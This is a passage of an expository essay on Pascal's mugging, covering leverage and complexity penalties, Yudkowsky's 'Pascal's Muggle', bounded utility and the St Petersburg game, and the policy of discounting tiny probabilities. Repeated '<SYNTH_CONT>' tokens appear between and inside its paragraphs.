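|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 60 bits | 2 |
| 10²² | 10⁻²² | 73 bits | 3 |
| 10⁸⁰ | 10⁻⁸⁰ | 266 bits | 9 |
| A googolplex | 1 in a googolplex | 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits | about 10⁹⁹ |

Each bit of evidence doubles the odds, so the mugger would provide 60 bits by correctly calling sixty tosses of a fair coin, if an honest Operator would be certain to get them right. This is a reasonable standard for Bostrom's original offer. Two feats are enough to make Pascal take the promise seriously, and he could see both in one evening.

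The penalty also allows someone to believe she has unusual influence when she has good evidence for it. Yudkowsky considers the roughly 10¹¹ humans who have ever lived, whose choices may decide whether about 10⁸⁰ centuries of future life happen. The prior probability of being in that group is about 10⁻⁶⁸, so it takes 226 bits of evidence to overcome. But someone who looks around a room on Earth has experiences that hardly any of those future beings would share, and her eyes send her brain about a million bits a second. Yudkowsky concludes that to believe she has a given influence, a person needs experiences at least as rare as that influence.

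The counting argument assumes that Pascal should think of himself as a random draw from everyone in the world the mugger describes. A bystander who hears the whole conversation can't affect anybody, so if the penalty applies only to the person with the influence, she could rationally believe the mugger while Pascal could not, though they have the same evidence. To avoid this, the penalty must cover everyone close to the decision, on the grounds that few people in such a vast population would be standing in that alley. The penalty then becomes a claim about where one should expect to find oneself in a very large world. Philosophers disagree about how to reason about that, and Yudkowsky himself worried that his proposal might have crazy implications there.

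### Why both penalties are needed

With the leverage penalty alone, Pascal is too easy to persuade. If his prior credence is exactly 1/*n*, an offer of *n* utils is worth 1 util before the mugger gives any evidence, so paying is an even trade. If the mugger then calls one coin toss correctly, the offer is worth 2 utils and Pascal hands over his wallet. Yudkowsky imagines an agent who gives the mugger's claim a probability of exactly 1/3↑↑↑3. Five dollars then buys one expected life, so the agent haggles, offers a penny for 1/500 as many lives, and leaves happy when the mugger accepts.

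The sums also fail to converge. If each stake *n* has its own hypothesis with probability 1/*n*, each of these infinitely many hypotheses adds 1 to the expected stake. The probabilities themselves would also add up to infinity, so one agent couldn't coherently hold them all.

Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the mugger's story takes 40 bits to specify. Its prior probability is then about 10⁻¹²/*n*, so the offer's expected value is about 10⁻¹² utils for any *n*. If the mugger correctly calls one coin toss, the expected value doubles to 2 × 10⁻¹² utils. If he instead performs one billion-to-one feat, it rises to a thousandth of a util. Pascal refuses in both cases. A second such feat raises the expected value to about a million utils, and Pascal pays. The sum of the expected stakes across different hypotheses is now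 the sum of their complexity penalties, which a suitable programming language keeps below 1.

This combined prior avoids de Blanc's theorem because it breaks his first assumption. Computing a minimum credence for a hypothesis requires running the program to find the size of the stake, and some programs never finish. No general method can identify all of these programs in advance, so no program can compute a minimum for every entry in the list. This also makes the prior difficult to use, since an agent can't always tell how large a penalty to apply.

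### Pascal's Muggle

The last row of the table leads to Yudkowsky's main objection. In his example, a mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars. The agent replies that the probability of having so much influence is about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into black robes with galaxies in them, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. The agent still refuses, because he can accept that the mugger has magical powers but not that the mugger will save a googolplex people. Yudkowsky calls this agent Pascal's Muggle, after the word for people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

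No evidence could change the Muggle's mind. Yudkowsky imagines a century of sensory data at a million bits a second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit, and says that the likelihood ratio of all this data could not exceed 10 to the power 10²⁶. Multiplying out his figures gives a lower limit, about 10 to the power 4 × 10¹⁶, but both are far too small to overcome the odds against the mugger, which are 10 to the power 10¹⁰⁰. Long before the evidence was strong enough to convince him, the Muggle would think it more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves by chance than that the mugger was telling the truth.

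A few days later the Muggle is at work in a physics institute when a colleague brings him simple equations that explain dark energy and fit all the telescope data. He calculates that if the equations are true, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. People alive today could then affect that many by preventing or causing a catastrophe, so he rejects the equations. His colleague suggests that her own actions might make no difference. He replies that so few humans have ever lived that her share of the responsibility could hardly be below one part in ten trillion, and that share of a googolplex is still an enormous number of people.

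This is worse than stubbornness towards a mugger, because the Muggle rejects ordinary scientific equations on the basis of what they would allow his descendants to do. His credence is above zero, but it does not meet Pruss's requirement that a theory be open to evidence someone could actually obtain.

Yudkowsky's partial answer is that evidence can change what an agent does even when it hardly changes what he believes. An agent who has seen the sky open still thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying, but the sight is at least a billion times more likely if the mugger is telling the truth. With the leverage penalty alone, this multiplies the expected number of lives saved by a billion, whatever number the mugger named, so the agent pays. Yudkowsky calls this reasoning suspicious and "overly clever", and he is uneasy about an agent who hands over money when he thinks the probability that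 it will do any good is about 10⁹/3↑↑↑3.

The mugger can also demand more. If one feat makes his offer worth a billion utils, Pascal should give up everything he has for it, including the 20,000 happy days he can otherwise expect. With a complexity penalty of 40 bits, the mugger only needs a second feat. Pascal would then give up his whole future for a promise of 10¹⁰⁰ days that he believes with a credence of about 10⁻⁹⁴. Naming a larger number no longer helps the mugger, but a good enough display can still persuade Pascal to accept an almost hopeless chance.

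### Rethinking the prior

If Yudkowsky saw the gap in the sky, he would pay and admit that his prior was wrong. An agent with sensible credences should almost never give a hypothesis a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and then see evidence favouring it by ten billion to one. If that happens, he thinks, the agent should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether the first figure was a mistake, rather than simply accept the updated probability of 10⁻⁹⁰.

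The mugger has a strong reply. If Pascal knows that he would believe the promise after seeing the sky open, there is a limit to how low his credence in it can consistently be now. It must be at least his credence that he will see the sky open, multiplied by the credence he would then have in the promise. Suppose these are 10⁻³⁰ and one half. His present credence is then at least 5 × 10⁻³¹, so an offer of 10³³ days has an expected value of at least 500 utils, even if the mugger doesn't open the sky.

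If Pascal's credence in that promise stays below 10⁻³³, the display can raise it to at most one in a thousand. For a promise of 10⁵⁰ days, the limit is 10⁻²⁰. So for any display Pascal might realistically see, some promises are too large for it to make him believe them. His credences can lead him to refuse every unsupported promise, or they can allow obtainable evidence to persuade him of any promise, but they can't consistently do both.

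Yudkowsky accepts the inconsistency. A reasoner with limited computing power doesn't know everything that follows from its assumptions. It might give a theorem a probability of 50 per cent, then see a lemma that makes the proof obvious and give the theorem and lemma together 90 per cent. It has seen no new data, but it has discovered that its first estimate was wrong. Likewise, he says, only a real gap in the sky, not an imaginary one, would show him that he had reasoned badly about his prior. People often revise their opinions sensibly in this way, but this defence is harder to accept from Pascal once he has agreed with the mugger about which display would convince him.

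Pascal's change of heart may also have a simpler explanation. A fraud can easily claim magical powers, and he profits if the victim believes him. Someone who can tear open the sky doesn't need to lie to get five dollars, so the display removes the usual reason to doubt the man. On this view, Pascal can ignore the size of any number that rests only on a stranger's word, yet respond to numbers he can check, such as how many birds a conservation project would save. That distinction works well for charity appeals. But unless his credence in the bare claim falls as the stake grows, a googolplex lives still outweigh any worry about being cheated, and he needs some other reason to leave them out of the calculation.

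### Choosing beliefs for their consequences

Critics object that these priors reverse the proper order of reasoning, in which an agent first works out what is probable and then decides what to do. Someone who adopts a prior because it stops him from paying muggers has started with the decision and adjusted his beliefs to suit it. The Muggle's rejection of his colleague's equations shows why this matters beyond muggings.

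A defender of the leverage penalty can answer that every prior needs an assumption that evidence can't justify. Suppose a coin lands heads 99 times in a row. If Pascal began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely, he must still give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, because the two sequences that remain had the same prior probability. To learn from the run of heads, he must have started with more confidence in orderly sequences than in disorderly ones. He can't justify that confidence by saying that the world has been orderly so far, because this assumes that the past is a guide to the future. People accept a preference for simplicity because they can't learn without it. If that is legitimate, perhaps they may also accept a leverage penalty because they can't compare their options without it.

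The comparison helps, but the need for a prior doesn't by itself determine which one to use. Many assumptions would make learning possible, including a preference for simple hypotheses with an exception for one complicated favourite. Similarly, Pascal could keep his wallet if his credences fell as 1/*n*², as 1/2ⁿ, or in many other ways, but how much evidence he should demand would depend on the rate. Hanson's counting argument does favour a specific rate. The proportional penalty also fits some familiar cases. In a close election with *N* voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is very roughly 1/*N*, while the number of people affected grows with *N*. Such cases give no direct evidence about numbers like a googolplex.

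Yudkowsky asked what the world would have to be like for the combined penalty to be accurate. His best answer was a collection of universes, one for each program, in which simpler programs get a larger share of reality and each universe divides its share among everything in it. He called what was being shared "magical reality fluid" to mark how confused he was about it. He first presented the proposal as a partly open problem and later called it "wide-open".

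Some critics would rather change Pascal's utilities than his credences. Utilities represent what he cares about, so if they commit him to paying, he has some reason to doubt that they are accurate. His credences are supposed to fit the world, and the size of a prize is a poor reason to think it doesn't exist. A limit on utility would make his expected utilities converge without changing his credences, and de Blanc suggests this may be the simplest approach.

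## Putting a limit on utility

Suppose that Pascal's utility for happy days has an upper limit, which decision theorists call a bound. One function of this kind gives *n* happy days a utility of

u(*n*) = *B*(1 − e^(−*n*/*B*)),

where *B* is the bound and e is about 2.718. Let *B* be 10¹² utils. While *n* is small compared with *B*, the formula gives almost exactly *n*. The first happy day is still worth 1 util, and the 20,000 days that Pascal can otherwise expect are worth 20,000 utils to within a thousandth. After about 10¹² days each further day adds much less, and no number of days is worth as much as 10¹² utils.

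| Days promised | Utility if he gets them | Expected utility at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ | Expected utility at a credence of 10⁻¹¹ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 20,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10¹¹ | 9.5 × 10¹⁰ | 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.95 |
| 10¹² | 6.3 × 10¹¹ | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.3 |
| 10¹³ | just under 10¹² | just under 10⁻⁴ | just under 10 |
| 10¹⁸ | just under 10¹² | just under 10⁻⁴ | just under 10 |

With a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, Pascal values every promise at less than a ten-thousandth of a util, so he keeps his wallet. He has the same credence as before and still maximises expected utility, so he has given up only premise 2, that utility is unbounded. With a credence of 10⁻¹¹, though, he should hand over his wallet for any promise of more than about 105 billion days.

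In general, let *p* be the highest credence Pascal gives to any of the mugger's promises, and let *c* be the utility he would lose by paying. He refuses every promise if *p* × *B* is less than *c*. If *p* × *B* is greater than *c*, and his credence stays at *p* however much the mugger promises, some promise is large enough to make him pay.

Threats work the same way if the disutility of harm is also limited. Let *n* days of misery have a utility of −u(*n*). With the credences used earlier, refusing raises the probability of the harm by 10⁻¹⁶, so even when the threat is 3↑↑↑↑3 days of misery, paying is worth only a ten-thousandth of a util to Pascal. If refusing raised the probability by 10⁻¹¹, paying to avoid a large enough harm would be worth almost 10 utils, and he would hand over the wallet. Limiting only the utility of happiness would not protect him from threats. A mugger who promises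 bliss for paying and misery for refusing can have up to twice the effect, because the best and worst outcomes differ by 2*B* in utility.

When every utility is below *B*, adding zeros to the promise no longer helps the mugger, but evidence still does. After he performs two feats, each with odds of a billion to one against, Pascal thinks the promise is about 99 per cent likely to be kept, and he pays. The expected-utility sums that diverge in de Blanc's theorem now converge, because credences that add up to 1 cannot give a total above *B*. The sealed envelope that had infinite expected value when *a*(*n*) was 10⁻¹⁶/*n*² now has an expected value of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ utils.

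Pascal still needs a reason for the bound other than wanting to keep his wallet.

### The St Petersburg game

The oldest argument for a bound comes from the St Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli devised in 1713. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019) gives the version that his cousin Daniel presented to the academy in St Petersburg. Peter pays Paul 2ᵏ⁻¹ ducats if a coin first lands heads on toss *k*, which has a chance of 1/2ᵏ. Like the ruble game that Hiller and Hasan's Pascal played, this one has an infinite expected payout. Yet Nicolaus wrote in a letter, quoted in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022), that there was "no person of good sense who wished to give merely 20 coins" to play.

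Daniel Bernoulli replied that extra money matters less to people the more they have. If the utility of a sum is its logarithm, and Paul's existing wealth is ignored, the game is worth 2 ducats to him. If utility is instead the square root of the sum, as Gabriel Cramer suggested, the game is worth about 2.9 ducats.

In 1934 Karl Menger showed that this only works for Bernoulli's prizes. If Paul's utility is logarithmic, Peter can offer e^(2ᵏ) ducats for a game that ends on toss *k*. The prize is worth 2ᵏ utils, so each possible length adds 1 util and the total is infinite again. Peter can do the same with any unbounded utility function, since he can always find a prize worth at least 2ᵏ utils, but not with a bounded one. With Pascal's function, Bernoulli's game with happy days for prizes is worth about 20.5 utils, because each of the first forty or so possible lengths adds at most half a util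 and the rest add very little.

Muller and Marwala name Kenneth Arrow and Robert Aumann among those who concluded that either utility or the number of tosses must be bounded. Arrow's theorem relies on a principle of continuity: if one gamble is better than another, changing what it pays in sufficiently improbable cases should not reverse the ranking. Suppose two St Petersburg games pay in utils, and the first is clearly better because it always pays one util more than the second. If the first game is changed to pay nothing when the coin hasn't landed heads by toss *k*, its expected utility becomes finite, while the second game's is still infinite. The ranking reverses however large *k* is, even though the change affects cases with a probability of only 1/2ᵏ. An agent who accepts the principle therefore can't have unbounded utility if such games are possible.

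*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs, 2020) reports that two later writers cite Aumann when they call bounded utility more psychologically realistic. Russell and Isaacs doubt that people's utility functions are in fact bounded. They add that a theory of rational choice should also cover possible people with rational preferences, whatever actual people are like. A similar argument for bounded utility is that nobody lives long enough to enjoy an unlimited prize, but this does not help against a mugger who offers a longer life.

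The usual axioms for expected utility don't require utility to be bounded if they cover only gambles with finitely many outcomes, as the forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out. With infinitely many outcomes, whether a bound is required depends on the axioms. Wakker (1993), in *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics," and Other Models*, extends the classical theories to unbounded utility using a condition called truncation-continuity. His approach can handle any distribution with a finite average, such as a bell curve. Another post, *Utility need not be bounded*, objects that it is circular to prefer a set of axioms because it implies a bound. The objection is fair, so the axioms need independent support.

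### Regret and infinitely many outcomes

Russell and Isaacs try to supply that support with a story about Lin, who values each extra dollar as much as the last. She owns ticket A for a St Petersburg game. A stranger in another town offers to swap it for $100 plus ticket B, which is for an identical game with a different coin. The journey costs $50, so the trade looks good and Lin sets off. When she arrives, she learns that ticket B has won $16. Ticket A, still undecided, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. Lin could have known before she left that she would refuse the trade whatever ticket B won, even a billion dollars, because every possible result is finite.

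The principle Lin violates extends the Sure Thing Principle, a standard rule from the economist and statistician Leonard Savage. Under this rule, one option is better than another before the answer to some question is known if it would be at least as good whatever the answer, and better for some answers. Savage's rule covers questions with finitely many answers, and Russell and Isaacs extend it to infinitely many. Whatever ticket A turns out to pay, Lin would rather have an undecided B, so by the extended rule B is better than A. But whatever B pays, she would rather have an undecided A, so A is also better than B.

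A bounded utility function can't produce this contradiction. A ticket's expected utility is an average of its expected utilities given each possible result, and an average can't be greater than everything it averages. Russell and Isaacs argue that the main reasons for accepting Savage's rule apply equally to the extended one. An agent who breaks either rule can end up following a plan that is sure to do worse than another available plan, or paying to avoid useful information. Someone could reject both rules, but it is hard to justify keeping only the finite one.

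Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, show another problem with unbounded utility: with gambles like the St Petersburg game, a coherent agent can't be indifferent between all gambles that offer the same prizes at the same odds. Suppose ticket X pays 2 utils if a coin first lands heads on toss one, 4 on toss two, 8 on toss three, and so on. Someone also tosses a penny. Ticket Y pays 2 utils if the penny lands heads and twice what X pays if it lands tails. Ticket Z pays 2 utils on tails and twice what X pays on heads. All three tickets give a half chance of 2 utils, a quarter chance of 4, and so on. Yet Y and Z together always pay 2 utils more than two copies of X.

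These results alone do not justify Pascal in keeping his wallet. Russell and Isaacs's extended rule forbids an endless series of prizes in which each is at least twice as good as the last, but it allows one prize to be infinitely better than another. In their example, Maggie prefers any chance of a trip to the aquarium to a certain trip to the park. Her preferences satisfy the rule because they contain no such endless series. *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries* (Russell 2020) proves that preferences like hers can be represented by sequences of bounded numbers, compared from the first number onwards, like words in a dictionary. If the mugger offered Pascal something infinitely better than his wallet, Pascal would satisfy the rule and still hand the wallet over. To keep it, he also has to deny that any prize is infinitely better than a happy day.

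Russell and Isaacs are themselves unsure about the extended rule. They quote Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's example of Methuselah, who says that he would prefer any chance of extra years of life, however small, to a dollar, as long as the number of years was large enough. This sounds reasonable, but it requires unbounded utility unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better than a dollar. Vann McGee objects that an agent with bounded utility must at some point prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand happy years in the remote future. He assumes that the bar is worth the same however long and happy the agent's life will be. Pascal's utility function depends on the total, so a long future makes the bar less valuable too, and Pascal would always choose the thousand years. Methuselah's case does not depend on McGee's assumption, and Pascal has to disagree with Methuselah.

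### Choices near the limit

Suppose Pascal can choose between 10¹³ happy days for certain and a 99.99 per cent chance of 10³⁰. The certain option is worth 10¹² × (1 − e⁻¹⁰), or about 999,955 million utils. The gamble is worth at most 0.9999 × 10¹², or 999,900 million. He therefore takes the certain option, by about 55 million utils, although the other prize is 10¹⁷ times as large and he would almost certainly get it. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call such a preference timid. They note that for an agent who ranks gambles by expected value, being timid amounts to having an upper bound on value.

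A lower bound produces stranger results. Kosonen describes two gambles on a fair coin. To put numbers on them, suppose that in the first, heads brings 10¹⁴ days of misery and tails brings one lollipop. In the second, heads brings 10²⁰ days of misery and tails brings two lollipops. With a bound of 10¹² utils, the extra misery lowers utility by only about 4 × 10⁻³² utils. If the second lollipop is worth even a billionth of a util, the second gamble is better. Beckstead and Thomas are sceptical of bounds, especially lower ones, since further years of suffering do not seem to become less bad.

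A defender can answer that utility is different from value. Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, describes a version on which every happy life is as valuable as the last, but the function that governs risky choices still levels off. On this view, Pascal values the later victims as much as the first but is unwilling to risk a good outcome for the sake of a better one. Barrett leaves open whether this removes the moral objection or whether the objection still arises in another form.

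Kosonen shows that when this version is combined with total utilitarianism, the view that a population is better if it contains more total well-being, it can favour a prospect that is worse for everyone. Suppose that a billion people can each have 10,000 happy days for certain, or all share a 99.99 per cent chance of 10²¹ days each. If the expected number of days measures how good a prospect is for a person, the gamble is far better for every one of them. But the totals are 10¹³ and 10³⁰ days, as in Pascal's own choice, so an agent with this bound chooses the certain option.

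### Value that already exists

So far Pascal has started from zero utility. This is nearly right if he cares only about his own life, because 20,000 days is tiny compared with 10¹². An agent who cares about everyone also has to count the happiness and misery that already exist, which can change its answer to the mugger.

With the function used here, a fixed stock of happiness makes no difference, because it reduces the value of the wallet and of the prize by the same factor, but a stock of misery does. If the world contains 10¹⁴ more days of misery than of happiness, the wallet, which is worth one more happy day, adds only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ utils. But 10¹⁸ happy days would raise the total utility from nearly −10¹² to nearly 10¹². At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, the mugger's offer is worth about 2 × 10⁻⁴ utils, vastly more than the wallet, so Pascal pays even though the mugger is no more credible than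 before. Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, raises a general objection of this kind. If we refuse to base our choices on tiny chances of vast value, they come to depend on remote events we can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

The shape of the utility function also matters. Barrett imagines a charity that would certainly save 1,000 lives and a research project with a 90 per cent chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. If utility rose in a straight line up to a limit, and the world were already 1,000 lives short of that limit, the charity would be worth 1,000 and the research 900. With Pascal's smoother function, the research is worth more however many happy lives there are already.

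Smoothness helps less when the agent doesn't know how much value exists. In another of Barrett's cases, the agent almost certainly lives in a big world, but has a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of being alone in a small one. It can choose either to add 10⁶⁰ lives if the world is big or to add one life if the world is small. Suppose the agent uses Pascal's function and the big world already contains 10¹⁴ happy days. Adding any number of days to that world is worth at most about 4 × 10⁻³² utils, while a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of adding one day to an empty world is worth 10⁻¹⁸ utils. The agent therefore chooses a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of adding one life over a near certainty of adding 10⁶⁰. Barrett calls this kind of verdict "worse than fanatical".

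A mugger could exploit a limit on utility with a modest promise. Suppose the world seems to contain 10¹⁴ happy days, but Pascal has a credence of 10⁻³⁰ that they are an illusion and that hardly anything else exists. If they are, he thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the mugger runs the illusion and will give him a million happy days for his wallet. In that case, paying has an expected value of 999 utils, which is 1,000 from the promise minus 1 for the wallet. Weighted by his credence in the illusion, this adds about 10⁻²⁷ utils to the expected value of paying. If the world is real, losing the wallet lowers his utility by only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. So Pascal pays, even though his credence in getting the million days is only 10⁻³³.

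### Where to put the limit

None of the arguments for a bound determines how high it should be. A bound of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ utils would make the expected utility of every St Petersburg game finite, but Pascal would still value Bostrom's original offer at almost exactly 100 utils and pay. With a bound of 10¹⁸, the offer is worth about 63 utils, and a larger promise is worth up to 100. The mugger could also avoid naming a number by promising Pascal half of all the utility it is possible to have, which with the same bound and a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ would be worth 50 utils.

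Even if utility is capped at 10¹² utils, a mugger who can produce some evidence can still succeed. A single feat with odds of a billion to one against it raises Pascal's credence to about 10⁻⁷, so a large enough promise has an expected value of almost 100,000 utils. Pascal should then give up all 20,000 days he can otherwise expect for a one-in-ten-million chance of the reward. A weaker feat could still have justified a smaller demand.

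Lowering the upper limit on utility would prevent this, but a limit of 10¹² is already too low for some moral choices. Eight billion people with 20,000 happy days each ahead of them have 1.6 × 10¹⁴ days in total. If the agent counts only those days, saving everyone is better than saving half by only about 2 × 10⁻²³ utils. The agent would rather save half of humanity for certain than take a one-in-a-billion risk of saving nobody in order to save everyone. Raising the limit to 10¹⁶ gives sensible results here, because utility is then almost proportional to the number of people saved. But with that limit, the mugger's best offer, at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, is worth almost exactly as much as the wallet. If the agent also wants to give proper weight to future generations, it needs a still higher limit and will pay the mugger.

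Pascal might say that the bound describes what he wants, since on a common view utilities only represent preferences. A bound of 10¹² then means that he would not give up a happy day for a chance below 10⁻¹² of any outcome, however good. On this view he doesn't have to discover a limit to value itself. But he also can't use the bound to explain why he should refuse the mugger, because his refusal is one of the preferences it represents. The consistency arguments give him a reason to have some bound, but his own attitudes to risk have to determine where it is.

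*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a recent forum post defending bounded utility, takes a similarly personal approach. Its author doesn't use the bound for real decisions but finds that thinking of a utility function as having a maximum and a minimum brings "ontological clarity". A bounded function need not have either, though. On Pascal's function, more happy days are always better, so he can accept a limit on utility without believing that any life is as good as possible. This answers one worry about bounds, but he still has to decide how high to set his.

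### If utility might be unbounded

Pascal may not be sure that his utility is bounded. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that it is unbounded, and the mugger promises 10²⁴ happy days. If utility is bounded, the promise is worth 10⁻⁴ utils. If it is unbounded, the promise is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 10²⁴, or 100 million utils, and a one-in-a-million chance of that is worth 100. Averaging over the two possibilities, Pascal should pay. If his credence in unbounded utility is lower, the mugger just has to promise more.

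Beckstead and Thomas argue that an agent who uses expected utility to deal with uncertainty about value will follow any theory on which tiny chances of vast value determine the best choice, as long as the agent gives that theory some credence. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, finds the same problem in the proposal that people who are unsure which moral theory is true should average the theories' verdicts, weighted by their credence in each.

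In *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues from the case of someone who thinks value is equally likely to be bounded or unbounded and has three options. Option A gives 50,000 units of value if value is bounded. Option B gives 10 billion units if it is unbounded. Option C gives a one-in-a-googol chance of infinite value if it is unbounded, where a googol is 10¹⁰⁰. B seems better than A, because it offers far more at the same odds. C is better than B if value is unbounded, and neither gives anything otherwise. So C is better than A.

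In a reply to the post, Michael O'Connor objects that the argument assumes a common unit of value for the two theories. Pascal's calculation above does too, since it assigns the first happy day 1 util on both. Another way to compare theories is to give the distance between the best and worst outcomes the same weight in each, but this fails here because an unbounded theory has no such distance. Bentham's Bulldog responds that common units are unnecessary as long as some outcome under the unbounded theory is clearly better than some outcome under the bounded one. This avoids the need for a complete scale but still requires one comparison between the theories, which O'Connor could also reject.

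Pascal can instead accept that B is better than A and deny that C is better than B. The step from B to C assumes that if value is unbounded, he should take the risks that the unbounded theory recommends. But he might believe that value is unbounded and still use a bounded utility function to make risky choices, as in the version Barrett describes. If he also applies that function to his uncertainty about value, no promise from the mugger is worth more than 10⁻⁴ utils, so he keeps his wallet.

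The mugger can then ask how sure Pascal is that he should use a bounded function for this. If Pascal has any doubt and averages over the possible answers in the same way as before, the unbounded theory again determines the result. To prevent this, he has to use a bounded function at some stage without including his doubts about it in the calculation. That may sound like the dogmatism of giving the mugger's claim zero credence, but someone who averages over the theories on an unbounded scale has also chosen a rule for acting under uncertainty and left any doubts about that rule out of the average.

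## Leaving out tiny or outlandish chances

Pascal could keep both his credence of 10⁻¹⁶ and his unbounded utility if he gave the mugger's promise no weight when deciding. This denies the second half of premise 5, that every outcome counts at its full probability. The philosopher Bradley Monton (2019) calls the policy Nicolausian discounting. An agent who follows it still believes that improbable things might happen, but treats every probability below some threshold as zero when maximising expected utility.

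Kosonen reports that Monton suggests ignoring chances below 1 in 2 quadrillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. Pascal's credence in the promise is a fifth of that, so he would ignore it when deciding. Paying then loses him 1 util and gains him nothing, and the mugger can't change this by promising more.

### Disbelieving and disregarding

On the night of the mugging, Pascal behaves just like someone who is certain that the mugger is lying. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington 2022) describes how agents behave when they exclude a possibility from a decision. They stop caring how small its probability is or how bad its outcome would be, and they turn down every bet on it. If a credence were only a willingness to bet, Pascal's credence that the mugger is telling the truth would be zero.

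The difference appears when Pascal gets evidence. Suppose the mugger calls coin tosses, and each correct call doubles Pascal's credence. After two correct calls it is 4 × 10⁻¹⁶, still below Monton's threshold. After the third it is 8 × 10⁻¹⁶, so the promise of 10¹⁸ days counts in full and paying is worth 799 utils. If he had started with a credence of zero, it would still be zero.

Discounting also lets Pascal refuse the mugger tonight, by ignoring his tiny credence in the promise, and still pay if the sky opens. He could not do this by adjusting his credences. Because he would believe the mugger if the sky opened, his credence in the promise could not consistently fall below 5 × 10⁻³¹ on the earlier figures, and a large enough promise would make paying worthwhile even at that credence.

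The drawback is that Pascal's plans can conflict with his later choices. Suppose he ignores chances below 10⁻⁹, values each happy day at 1 util, and has a 1 per cent chance of winning 100 happy days. If he wins, a friend will let him swap the 100 days for a 10⁻⁸ chance of 10¹² days. Today, planning to swap would give him a 10⁻¹⁰ chance of the larger prize, which he ignores, so he wants to keep the 100 days. Once he has won, the chance is 10⁻⁸, which he counts, so the swap is worth 10,000 utils to him and he will accept it. Because he knows this today, he would give up half a util to have the offer withdrawn, although he could keep the 100 days without that sacrifice by declining the swap.

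Decision theorists call an arrangement like this a money pump. Kosonen thinks money pumps may be one of the hardest problems for every version of discounting. One remedy Kosonen considers is resolute choice, which means making a plan and sticking to it. This would save Pascal the half util, but it would be a bad policy if the sky opened, because tonight's plan ignores that possibility and so gives him no reason to pay if it happens.

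Nicholas J. J. Smith (2014) defends the weaker position that a rational agent may ignore tiny probabilities but doesn't have to. Pascal could then rationally keep his wallet, but paying would not be a mistake either, so the position gives a victim who is inclined to pay no reason to refuse.

### Choosing a threshold

Monton named the policy of ignoring very small chances after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who proposed it in 1714 for his own St Petersburg game. Bernoulli wrote that very improbable cases "must be neglected and counted for nulls". In Peter and Paul's version, each possible length of the game adds half a ducat to its expected value. Ignoring every length whose probability is below the threshold leaves a finite number of half ducats.

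Kosonen describes two early thresholds. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people usually ignore it. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the chances of dying within a day at 47 and at 37, because he thought nobody would worry about it. The table shows the game's value under each threshold, and how many coin tosses the mugger must call correctly to raise Pascal's credence from 10⁻¹⁶ to the threshold.

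| Threshold | Value of the St Petersburg game, in ducats | Correct calls the mugger needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (Buffon) | 6.5 | 40 |
| 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet) | 8.5 | 37 |
| 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton) | 25 | 3 |

Buffon's threshold gives the St. Petersburg game a modest price and makes it harder for the mugger to succeed, but it also means ignoring a one-in-a-million chance of death. Monton's threshold is low enough to take that risk into account, but it values the game above the 20 coins that Nicolaus thought no sensible person would pay. It also lets the mugger succeed after three lucky guesses. He can then ask for everything Pascal owns, because a large enough promise outweighs any price once its probability is above the threshold. Kosonen credits Beckstead and Thomas with the point that no threshold rules out all the objectionable choices without ruling out others too. A chance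 of 1 in 2 quadrillion is no better a reason to give up a good life than a slightly smaller chance. Making the threshold vague might soften this contrast, but the mugger could still exploit chances well above it.

People already act on some very small chances. The forum post *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* mentions that pilots train for engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 flight hours, and that astronomers search for asteroids large enough to devastate the planet, which strike with a probability of about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ per century. The post argues that nobody should dismiss a one-in-a-million risk as a Pascal's mugging, but leaves open whether a probability of 10⁻⁶⁰ calls for a different rule.

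Kaj Sotala tries to derive the threshold from the reasons for maximising expected utility. One reason is that average winnings over a long series of similar bets tend to approach the expected value. In *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, he imagines a deal with a 10⁻²¹ chance of creating 10¹⁰⁰ happy lives. Someone who accepted such a deal every second for 60 years would make about 1.9 billion of them, and the probability that none would succeed is 0.999999999998. Sotala therefore suggests ignoring a probability if an agent who accepted such deals for a lifetime could expect fewer than one to succeed.

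He admits that "once" is probably too high, because people who followed it would not wear seat belts. A commenter offers to run an "inverse lottery" for anyone who follows the rule. Of ten thousand ticket holders, one must pay $20,000 and the rest receive $1 each. They lose about a dollar each on average, but they take part because they ignore the small chance of having to pay, and the organiser makes $10,001. Another objection in the comments is that someone who lives for 80 years would ignore a catastrophe that happens every 80.01 years and devote her life to preventing one that happens every 79.99 years. Lowering the required number of occurrences only moves this jump, and there is no obvious number to choose.

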